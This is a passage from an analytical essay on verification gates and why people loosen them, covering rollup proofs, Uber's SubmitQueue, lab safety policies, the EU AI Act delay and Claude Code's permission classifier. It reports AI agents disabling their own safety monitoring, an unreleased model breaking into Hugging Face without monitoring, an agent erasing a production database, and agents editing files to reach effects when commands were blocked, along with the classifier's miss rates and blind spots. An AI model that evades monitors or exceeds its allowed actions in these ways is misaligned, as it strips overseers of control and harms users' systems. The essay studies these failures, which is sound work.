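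The delay also costs honest users money. At 5% annual interest, locking up $1 million for a week costs about $960. Optimism (2026), which develops software for optimistic rollups, says custody providers and market makers are among the businesses that would benefit from faster withdrawals.

*Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)* reports that many users go through third-party bridges instead of relying on Ethereum's guarantees, and attributes the underuse of Ethereum mainly to the limitations of optimistic proofs and to Ethereum's limited data capacity. Deferring a check can therefore delay friction without removing it, and people may bypass the check when they reach it.

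### How faster proving has changed the choice

Rollups had a good reason to defer checking when validity proofs were slow and expensive. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, reports that the time to prove an Ethereum block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and the cost fell 45-fold. With suitable hardware, provers could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds. Rollups can use the same kind of technology.

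Base has partly moved away from its purely optimistic design. Base's *Proof System* gives two reasons: withdrawals took at least seven days, and false results could become final if challengers could not afford to dispute them all. The replacement, Azul, was live by 21 May 2026, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*.

Azul accepts two kinds of evidence. One is a signed result from secure hardware that repeats the computation. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets Ethereum confirm the result without repeating the computation. A result with both becomes final after one day. A result with only one originally took seven days, which Base later reduced to five.

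Most results still have only the hardware's signature, so Base still needs watchers. Anyone can watch, and whoever disproves a hardware-signed result receives the deposit behind it. But watchers who deter all fraud collect nothing, so Base also runs its own challenger.

Optimism announced in February 2026 that it would make validity proofs standard in its software. But its next major upgrade, described in *Upgrade 19*, still used fraud proofs for withdrawals. The trend is towards checking first, but neither system has completed the change.

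Security is an obstacle as well as speed. Kadianakis warns that many provers rely on unproven mathematical assumptions, some of which researchers have recently disproved. A system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make a forgery about a million times easier. A forged proof could let an attacker create money from nothing. The Ethereum Foundation has asked developers to reach 128 bits of security, without relying on unproven assumptions, by the end of 2026.

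### Uber's shared codebase

Deferring verification works poorly when too many changes fail, as happened at Uber. Its developers add their changes to a shared main version of the code. A change could pass its own tests but still break the main version when combined with another, and Uber found such conflicts only after both had been added.

*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) reports a 5% chance of a real conflict when two pending changes affected the same part of the code, and a 40% chance with 16 such changes. During one week, the main version of Uber's iPhone code passed all its tests only 52% of the time.

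Undoing a bad change also took a long time. Before one release of the passenger app, developers added hundreds of changes within minutes that together made the app much slower. Engineers spent several hours narrowing down the cause while new changes made the problem worse, and they had to block further changes until the search was finished.

Testing every change in a single queue would have been even less practical. If developers submit 1,000 changes a day and each takes 30 minutes to test, the last one waits more than 20 days.

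Uber instead built SubmitQueue, which tests changes in parallel by predicting which will pass. Suppose Alice submits a change just before Bob does. If hers will probably pass, the system immediately starts testing Bob's change combined with hers. If Alice's change does pass, the test of Bob's is already under way. If hers fails, the system tests Bob's without it. Neither change enters the main version before passing, so a wrong prediction only wastes computing time.

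Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that the main version passed all its tests at every point after SubmitQueue's launch. The system later handled tens of thousands of changes a month, but it abandoned 40% to 65% of its test runs before they finished. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved system that runs only the tests it is most likely to need. It also lets a small change overtake a large one if the small change gets the same result with and without the large one.

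This roughly halved the number of test runs per change. For Go code, the 95th-percentile wait fell from 34 minutes to 19. SubmitQueue runs tests, not formal proofs, but a formal gate could use the same method to shorten waits without admitting anything unchecked.

### Undo for AI agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies deferred verification to AI agents. It argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would carry it out. The system lets an agent act, shows the user the result, and offers to undo the action. The user does the checking, but a formal checker could do this wherever somebody can write a specification for the result.

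How well GoEX can undo an action depends on the kind of action.

| Action | How to undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Database change that the user has not yet confirmed | Cancel the transaction | Slower, and other users may have to wait |
| Database change already in effect | Run a reverse operation written by the language model | The operation may not restore everything |
| Change to a file | Restore a saved version | Covers only files in a chosen folder |
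| Slack message | Delete it | Somebody may have read it |
| Email | Usually impossible soon after sending | Only restricted permissions can limit the harm |

For database and file changes, GoEX can try the model's reverse operation on a separate copy first. For outside services, it records whether each reversal worked, so that the model should be wrong "at most once". That may be tolerable for a Slack message, but a company could permanently lose its customer records if one reversal failed. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the agent to actions whose reversals they have confirmed themselves. Patil and colleagues present a design but do not measure how often the model's reversals succeed.

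A coding agent can often avoid this problem by working on a private copy, as transactions do in Kung and Robinson's method. Suppose it makes 50 edits, each taking 20 seconds to make and 60 seconds to check. If the agent waits for each check, the task takes 50 × 80 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. If it keeps working while the checks run in parallel, the task takes 50 × 20 + 60 = 1,060 seconds, or about 18 minutes.

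By the time the agent learns that an edit has failed, it has made only three more edits, so it loses about a minute of work. The agent works on a private copy, and nothing reaches the company's real systems until every check has passed. This is the best form of deferral for most software work, but it doesn't suit actions that an agent cannot carry out on a private copy, such as booking a flight or paying a supplier.

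### What makes deferral safe

When an output has to take effect before it is checked, it must stay reversible for as long as the check might take. A 30-second window for recalling an email provides no protection if the check takes a minute. The undo procedure also needs testing, so that any gaps in the backup are found before a check fails.

The gate should also limit how much damage an agent can do before a verdict arrives. If checks take up to an hour and the agent can make 10 purchases an hour of at most €50 each, it can spend at most €500 in that time. This is especially important if the agent might be malicious. The cost formula assumes that harmful actions occur at a fixed rate, but a malicious agent would choose the most damaging action available and take it before the check finished.

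Finally, each deferred check has to run by a fixed deadline. If developers produce 10,000 changes, 200 of them unsafe, and a tenth of the deferred checks never run, about 20 unsafe changes will stay in use. A 10% bypass rate would let through the same number, but with deferred checks the other 180 will also have been in use until they were checked.

### Whether people drop the check once the output is in use

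Critics of deferral argue that once people have what they want, they have little reason to finish checking it. Optimism's history supports this. cryptonewz (2024) reported that the company's rollup ran without fraud proofs until June 2024, although they were central to its security design. People used the rollup in the meantime, even though it relied instead on what Eco's *What Is an Optimistic Rollup* calls a privileged roll-back mechanism. Facebook's developers likewise ignored almost all of Infer's nightly reports about code already in the shared codebase.

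The bypass example shows why a late rejection is harder to enforce. A sound gate rejects every unsafe change, so all the expected harm comes from the 20% of changes it rejects. An average of 10 minutes of harm per change is therefore 50 minutes per rejected change. After an up-front rejection, the developer loses 120 minutes by repairing the change, or an expected 5 + 12 + 50 = 67 minutes by bypassing the gate, where the 5 minutes is the effort of bypassing. If the change is already in use, complying takes 140 minutes because the developer must also undo it. Ignoring the alarm takes no effort, so the expected loss is only 12 + 50 = 62 minutes. Deferral therefore increases the time saved by not complying from 53 minutes to 78.

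But organisations do not always let late checks lapse. Optimism eventually introduced fraud proofs, Base added stronger evidence, and Uber moved its checks to before the merge. In each case, the existing arrangement caused problems that users or developers could see, such as week-long withdrawals or a main version that was broken half the time. Deferred checks on an AI agent's work may not create similar pressure for improvement. If the agent's output seems to work and nobody is waiting for the verdict, the company may not notice that the checks have stopped.

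One remedy is to undo every output automatically unless it passes the check by the deadline. People could then no longer easily keep an output by ignoring the check. However, if the checker stayed down past the deadline, the gate would start removing good work that people relied on, and the company would be tempted to extend the deadline or switch the rule off.

It is often more practical to hold back only the irreversible step, as rollups do with withdrawals. An agent could prepare an invoice, reserve the money and update the accounts immediately, while the bank transfer waited for a successful check. An optimistic rollup lets a withdrawal through if nobody challenges it in time, but this transfer would stay blocked until the check passed. If the check were late or never ran, the supplier would complain about the missing payment, which would give the company a reason to fix the checker.

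## The case that a cheaper gate will still be loosened

Faster checks, fewer false alarms, fallbacks and deferred verification make a gate easier to use, but sceptics doubt that this will keep it strict. They argue that some friction cannot be removed, that users will use the time saved to do more work, and that the strongest reasons for weakening a safety rule have little to do with how well the gate runs. Their main concern is the gate's owner, who can loosen the rule for everybody at once.

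### Some false rejections are unavoidable

No amount of engineering can bring false rejections down to zero in general. The theorem that Pérez-Acle proved in November 2026 covers gates that judge a program from its code and approve it only on finite evidence that a machine can check. The specification can be as simple as "never open the safe", where opening the safe stands for any forbidden action. The proof uses programs of this form:

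```
work on this puzzle until you solve it
open the safe
```

The program is unsafe exactly when the puzzle has a solution, because only then does it reach the second line. The puzzle can be any computation that may or may not finish.

No gate can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. If such a gate existed, anyone could use it to find out whether a given computation ever finishes. They would write a program that does something unsafe only if the computation finishes, then run the computation while searching for evidence that the gate would accept for that program. Either the computation would finish, or the program would be safe and the search would eventually find the evidence. But Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can settle this question for every computation.

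The difficulty affects only approvals, because anyone can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it opens the safe. A program that has kept the safe shut for a million steps may still open it on the next one. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody had proved it when Pérez-Acle wrote. Without a proof, a sound gate has to refuse this short, readable program, even though it may well never open the safe.

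A time limit makes the question answerable. If programs may run for at most T steps, the gate can run each one in isolation for T steps and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code, then opens the safe if the checker approves it and does nothing if the checker refuses it. Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to react is therefore wrong, so the checker must run for at least a constant fraction of T steps.

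In a demonstration with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs written to defeat them. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was always right, and the other seven, including one that ran it for half the limit, were always wrong. A faster checker must either make mistakes or leave some cases undecided, and a sound gate blocks those undecided cases.

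The same paper contains the best reply. A gate does not need to approve every safe program, only the ones its users are entitled to run:

programs it must admit ⊆ programs it does admit ⊆ safe programs.

Pérez-Acle proves that a gate that always reaches a verdict can satisfy this condition if and only if some set of programs between the two ends has a membership test that always finishes. A company could meet the condition with the restricted coding style mentioned earlier if it needs no programs outside that style.

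The hard cases also seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of them unsafe, and ran each for a fixed number of steps. Running them for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs in the group of longest programs, while running them for 128 or more missed none. Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial, not typical".

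That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Its test approved anything that had not yet misbehaved, so it measured false acceptances by an unsound test, while the sceptics' argument is about false rejections by a sound gate. Another of Pérez-Acle's experiments, which is more relevant, applied sound methods to all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. The methods gave a safety verdict for 98.2% of them and were never wrong. For a rule against revealing a secret, they gave a verdict for only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known.

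Neither experiment shows how often a gate would refuse correct software written by an AI system. The theorem guarantees that some false rejections will remain, but it doesn't set a minimum rate. Many of the programs used in the proofs also have no practical use, such as a program that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate predicted. The limit that Wan and colleagues proved for gates with poor evidence is a bigger practical problem, because it applies to ordinary actions.

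### People also want work that the gate is right to refuse

A gate with no false rejections would still frustrate anyone who wants something the rule forbids. In the Airlock's travel example, the gate correctly refused to allow a booking at the unrated hotel, which cost the travel agency a commission. A more precise checker would refuse the same booking.

Correct rejections may cause most of the friction. In the collection of eBPF rejections described earlier, 81% involved real errors. If the same share applied to the developer in the bypass example, a checker that rejected only real errors would lower the rejection rate from 20% to just 16.2%. Complying would then take 10 + 0.162 × 120 = 29 minutes on average, still more than the 27 minutes a bypass takes.

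AI agents may also treat a safeguard as an obstacle to finishing their work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The reply is that most people whose work is correctly refused did not set out to break the rule. The eBPF programmers wanted working programs, and a repair loop could help them write those. If handling a rejection takes 50 minutes on average, as in the earlier repair example, complying with the perfectly precise gate takes 10 + 0.162 × 50 ≈ 18 minutes. Repair does not help when someone intends to break the rule, as an agency that wants its commission may.

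Greater precision also makes it harder to argue for loosening the gate. In an earlier example, a gate refused 200 unsafe changes and 800 safe ones. A developer who called a refusal a false alarm would be right 80% of the time, and a manager would have good reason to listen. If the gate refused the same 200 unsafe changes but only 10 safe ones, the developer would be right less than 5% of the time. Anyone who still wanted a refused change would have to argue openly for breaking the rule.

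Sometimes the rule is wrong. A specification that forbids sending customer data outside the company might block a report that the law requires. Correcting that mistake is not loosening the gate, because nobody meant it to block the report. But people who want a forbidden output have an incentive to call the rule mistaken. To guard against this, the owner can have somebody who gains nothing from the output decide, and record the reason for each change.

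### Savings may turn into more work

Sceptics also expect a rebound. If checking gets faster, people may submit more work or managers may set higher targets, until the wait is as long as before.

A queue shows how this could happen. In the simplest standard model, submissions arrive at random and one machine checks them in turn. The average time from submission to verdict is

s ÷ (1 − λ × s),

where s is the average time to check one submission and λ is the number of submissions per unit of time. If a check takes 6 minutes and 8 submissions arrive per hour, the machine is busy 80% of the time and a verdict takes 30 minutes. Halving the checking time to 3 minutes brings the wait down to 5 minutes. But if the faster gate encourages developers to submit 18 changes an hour, the machine is busy 90% of the time and the wait is back to 30 minutes.

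Higher targets can restore the pressure to bypass a gate even without a queue. With the repair loop from the earlier example, complying took the developer 20 minutes and bypassing was equivalent to 27. Of those 27 minutes, 5 were the developer's own effort and 22 represented the possible sanction and harm. Suppose a manager responds to the faster gate by setting a deadline so tight that each minute of the developer's time is worth twice as much. Complying is then equivalent to 40 ordinary minutes, and bypassing to 2 × 5 + 22 = 32. The developer again has reason to bypass the gate, although it is no slower.

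OpenAI's April 2025 update to its safety framework, which included automated tests alongside in-depth reviews, illustrates this risk but does not measure it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the update followed reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The automation may have been a response to pressure for speed, a way to allow even more speed, or both.

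A rebound is less worrying than a bypass because the extra work still goes through the gate. In the queue above, output would also have to more than double to cancel the gain from halving the checking time, and the owner can add machines before that happens.

False rejections differ because they do not depend on a queue. If a better checker cuts the false rejection rate from 20% to 10%, each change benefits equally, however many there are. But if output triples from 10,000 changes to 30,000, false rejections rise from 2,000 to 3,000, and a company that needs people to handle them would have more work than before.

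### Competition can loosen a rule before anyone tests it

The sceptics' last argument is that many safety rules weaken because of rivals, deadlines or politics. Boeing's staff, for example, played down MCAS because they feared more certification work and pilot training, not because a checker was slow or inaccurate. AI companies' safety frameworks are a more recent case. People rather than formal gates judge whether a model meets the requirements, but the companies face the same choice between keeping a rule and changing it.

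OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

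Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping a pledge to pause development and deployment. Its original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained the decision by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

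Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, cites a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if others do not. Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

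The policy states that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed its rule in anticipation of competitive pressure, before any pause had harmed it. This supports the sceptics, because a gate's owner could loosen it before finding out how much it hinders work.

Critics and defenders disagree about how much of a change this was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions always let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the new version as basically giving up on hard barriers to release, but considers an open change more honest than quietly breaking the old promise. An open change also shows outsiders that the rule is weaker, which a silent edit to a specification would not.

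### Gates can also tighten

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's Astra model might also have reached the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability. The company paused about two weeks of training and introduced monitoring that examines every token, or piece of text, that a model processes. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models.

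By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. This counts against the claim that competition only loosens safeguards, since OpenAI accepted considerable friction while its rivals kept working.

The sceptics can answer that it took a serious incident. Constantin reports that the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI also described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI proposed that all developers show they have adequate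 safeguards before passing agreed limits.

### Postponing the EU's high-risk rules

Laws can weaken for similar reasons. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of high-risk AI systems. These duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade body. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The duties now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028.

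The delay to the EU's high-risk AI rules was partly political. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, presented the delay as part of an agenda to simplify digital rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists reducing the regulatory burden among the Omnibus's aims.

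But companies also faced a practical obstacle, because the standards that translate the law's general requirements into concrete steps were unfinished. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have these standards and the necessary guidelines before the duties began. Without them, companies were like developers facing a gate with an incomplete specification.

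The same law also made the AI Act stricter in places. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, when the high-risk duties were still a year away.

### How competition and friction interact

The EU case suggests that outside pressure and friction are hard to separate. Competition makes a safeguard's cost matter more, and a company has less reason to remove a cheap one. If each week of delay costs a developer €10 million in sales, a check that delays a release by 12 weeks costs €120 million, while one that takes two days costs about €3 million. The developer faces the same rivals in both cases but gains much less by dropping the faster check.

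Anthropic's policy fits this pattern. It commits the company to maintaining or strengthening its protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, whatever other developers do. For models that could help create novel weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt defences that can withstand even well-resourced attackers, while Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses. The company seems to have kept firm commitments that it already knew how to meet and avoided ones that might be slow or impossible to meet. One company's policy is weak evidence, but it suggests that less burdensome safeguards could make firm commitments easier to keep.

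Faster checking does much less to prevent loosening when the rule forbids the product itself. If a model fails a safety requirement and nobody can fix it, the developer loses as much in sales from an instant verdict as from a slow one. Only a rule that also binds competitors removes the resulting disadvantage. Anthropic similarly writes in its policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

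### What would count against the sceptics

The best evidence against this case would come from gates that became much easier to use and then stayed just as strict for several years. An owner could test a gate's strictness by resubmitting the same set of outputs that it should refuse every month. If the gate started accepting one and nobody had decided that the old rule was mistaken, somebody had loosened it. Researchers could then compare gates that had become easier to use with similar ones that had not. If owners loosened both groups equally often, friction would probably not be the main cause.

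To test the rebound argument, researchers would need to track waiting times and workloads for years after a gate became faster, because managers may take months to adjust their targets. If waits stayed short throughout that period while output and targets rose, that would count against the sceptics.

The EU's new deadline will partly test this argument. If the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 with the standards in place, the lack of standards was probably an important cause of the first delay. If the standards are ready and the EU postpones the duties again, that would support the sceptics.

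OpenAI's monitoring provides another test. If the company accepts the 20% overhead for several years without a serious incident, while its rivals accept less, competitive pressure is weaker than the sceptics believe. If it drops the monitoring but keeps safeguards with less overhead, that would suggest that overhead decides which safeguards survive. The sceptics would have the stronger case if OpenAI reduced the overhead of the same monitoring to 1% and removed it anyway.

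## Does lower friction reduce bypassing?

Builders of verification tools expect people to stop bypassing a gate once complying takes less effort than going around it. Sceptics expect deadlines and competition to undo much of the gain from lower friction. Neither side can cite an experiment that varied the friction of a formal gate and counted bypasses. The closest recent evidence comes from AI coding agents that ask for permission before they act.

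### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for approval before running most commands or changing files. The user acted as the checker, and each prompt interrupted their work. The prompts were meant to guard against a real danger. In one case mentioned in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), an agent from another company, Cursor, erased a firm's production database and the backup stored with it.

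Users could avoid the prompts by starting Claude Code in a mode that switches off nearly all checks, or by writing standing rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. A rule that allows any Python program is almost as permissive as having no checks, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with checks switched off. It also reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, a share that was growing by about one percentage point a week. Users approved 97% of the prompts they did see.

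A high approval rate does not prove that people were careless, since most of the actions were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work, which suggests they read plans more closely than prompts.

Anthropic took these figures from its own usage data and published them to justify a change to its product. UpGuard (2026), a security company, found a similar pattern in 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public code repositories. About 14% allowed any Python program, about as many allowed any JavaScript program, and 22% allowed the command that permanently deletes files. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. Developers normally keep these files private, so the sample may overrepresent careless developers. Claude Code also suggested some of the rules itself, because it offers to add one when a user keeps approving similar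 actions.

OpenAI saw the same behaviour among users of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users turned off the restrictions or wrote overly broad rules. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python".

This evidence shows that friction and bypassing occur together, but friction is probably not the only cause of bypassing. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes an Anthropic study. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the share was over 40% among experienced users. Answering a prompt takes experienced users no longer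 than it takes new users. Experienced users may have grown tired of the prompts or come to trust the agent, or people who like to leave an agent alone may be more likely to keep using it.

### The check that replaced the prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an automatic check takes over most of the user's decisions. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

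1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without a check, because the user can review them later.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to a classifier. This is a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something.

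The classifier makes a quick first decision and reviews the action more carefully only if that decision is to block. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes, according to Anthropic's documentation.

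The classifier estimates statistically whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, without proving either. The case can therefore show how people respond to a less annoying gate, but not whether a formal checker could be made equally unobtrusive.

Auto mode achieves part of its low friction by letting more dangerous actions through, which a sound checker cannot do. In tests that Anthropic published in March, the quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the careful second check cut false rejections to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

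### How the check compares with people

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, the text of one permission prompt was secretly replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

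The testers had less to lose than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own code. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve prompts without reading them properly, but it did not measure whether they would switch the prompts off.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful each session was. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

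This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode and may have used different modes for different work. It also covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all six. If they flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions overall, 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto sessions would be seriously harmful, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic's post does not include the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

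### AmPermBench and the missed file edits

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling a job or cleaning up old files. Each request makes clear what the user wants but leaves open what the agent may touch or how much damage it could do. They compared auto mode's decisions on 253 resulting actions with the correct answers.

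Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. More than a third of all actions were file edits inside the project folder, which the classifier does not check. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often edited a file to get the same effect. Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, reports that auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions. The published rates imply that 51 of these were file edits. A Claude model labelled the actions as safe or dangerous, and people checked the labels.

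| Test of auto mode | Who ran it | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees | Anthropic | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 dangerous actions selected from real sessions | Anthropic | 17% | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | Anthropic, with a research vendor | 11% | Not measured |
| AmPermBench, all 253 actions | Ji and colleagues | 81% | 19.8% |
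| AmPermBench, the 160 actions the classifier examined | Ji and colleagues | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The results differ so much mainly because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while the testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic measured the 17% on 52 selected cases, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a figure for production traffic. With a sample that small, the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since the AmPermBench study appeared in April.

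AmPermBench shows that auto mode can miss most of the danger in ambiguous tasks. Nobody has published results for people on the benchmark, so it does not show whether users clicking through prompts would have caught more.

### Whether bypassing actually fell

The best measure would be the share of Claude Code sessions started with checks switched off, compared before and after auto mode became the default. Anthropic reported the earlier share, 25%, in its August post but has not announced a later figure, so it is unclear whether bypassing fell.

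There is some encouraging evidence from OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues report that most of the text Codex Desktop processes there now comes from sessions using Auto-review, a similar automatic check. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, and Auto-review did so three times. But sessions with fewer interruptions also run longer, so the share of text can overstate the share of sessions. If 40% of sessions used Auto-review and each processed three times as much text as the others, they would account for two-thirds of the total. The reported figure also doesn't separate users who had previously turned off the restrictions from those who had been answering prompts.

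Vorwerck (2026) interviewed some of Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at the software company Gusto had wanted the speed of working without checks and now considers auto mode a better choice. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer's colleagues hated the prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous, so he had started building an automatic check himself. These accounts illustrate how lower friction might reduce bypassing, but Anthropic selected and published them.

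Less encouragingly, the share of users with allow-rules was still growing in June, three months after auto mode launched. This may not mean much, since Anthropic offered auto mode only to users on the Team plan at first (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Allow-rules also tend to stay in a settings file once added, so their number can keep growing even if fewer people rely on them.

The new default mostly reached people who were not bypassing the prompts. Users who had made another mode their default, including the one without checks, kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. The mode without checks is still available, according to Anthropic's documentation. The change could still reduce bypassing in the long run if it keeps new users from tiring of the prompts and switching them off.

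### Lower friction or a looser gate

Anthropic reduced friction by replacing prompts with auto mode, but this also loosened the gate for some file edits. Manual mode asked about most file edits, while auto mode allows most edits inside the project folder without a check.

The answer looks different when the comparison is with how people actually used the prompts. Suppose a quarter of sessions skip the checks, and users in the rest stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did. Users would then stop only 0.75 × 13.6% = 10.2% of dangerous commands overall. A check that stopped 89% of the same commands would be far stricter, even though it prompted users about fewer of them. But someone who reads every prompt carefully could do better than the classifier, and Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such a user.

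Auto mode also lets developers loosen checks without switching them off. An organisation can add rules about what the classifier should block, but a developer can write personal exceptions that override some of them. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that the combination is "not a hard policy boundary". Researchers who counted only the sessions with checks switched off would miss these exceptions.

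A system can reduce the number of prompts without handing the decision to a classifier. *Aegis OS* (2026) lets an agent work on a private copy of the project and asks the user only once, before the result goes into the real one. Across 50 controlled tasks, this reduced prompts from 860 to 50. The researchers estimated how long people would have spent answering prompts but did not observe any users, so the test does not show whether fewer prompts reduce bypassing.

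Fewer prompts might also make people read each one more carefully. The testers were over three times as likely to stop a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 prompts, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. If people do read more carefully, less friction would improve safety even if they bypassed the gates just as often. However, if only one prompt remained, a user who approved it without reading it would be approving the whole task.

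### Evidence from offices, factories and programmers

In 2008, Beautement and colleagues described employees as having a limited "compliance budget". Each password rule or blocked website uses up some of their willingness to comply, and employees who run out start to ignore rules. People may therefore bypass a gate because of the burden of other policies, and easing those policies could reduce bypassing even if the gate stayed the same. The testers' declining attention fits this idea, but it could also be habit. Interviews like those Beautement and colleagues conducted can show why people ignore rules, but they can't be used to predict how many bypasses a faster gate would prevent.

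Factory workers bypass safety measures even when they are the ones at risk. In a survey published in 2006, the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that people had permanently or temporarily defeated about 37% of the guards and safety switches on metalworking machines. The figure is uncertain because it came from questionnaires rather than inspections of a random sample of machines. Guards can slow production or make it hard to set up a machine or clear a blockage.

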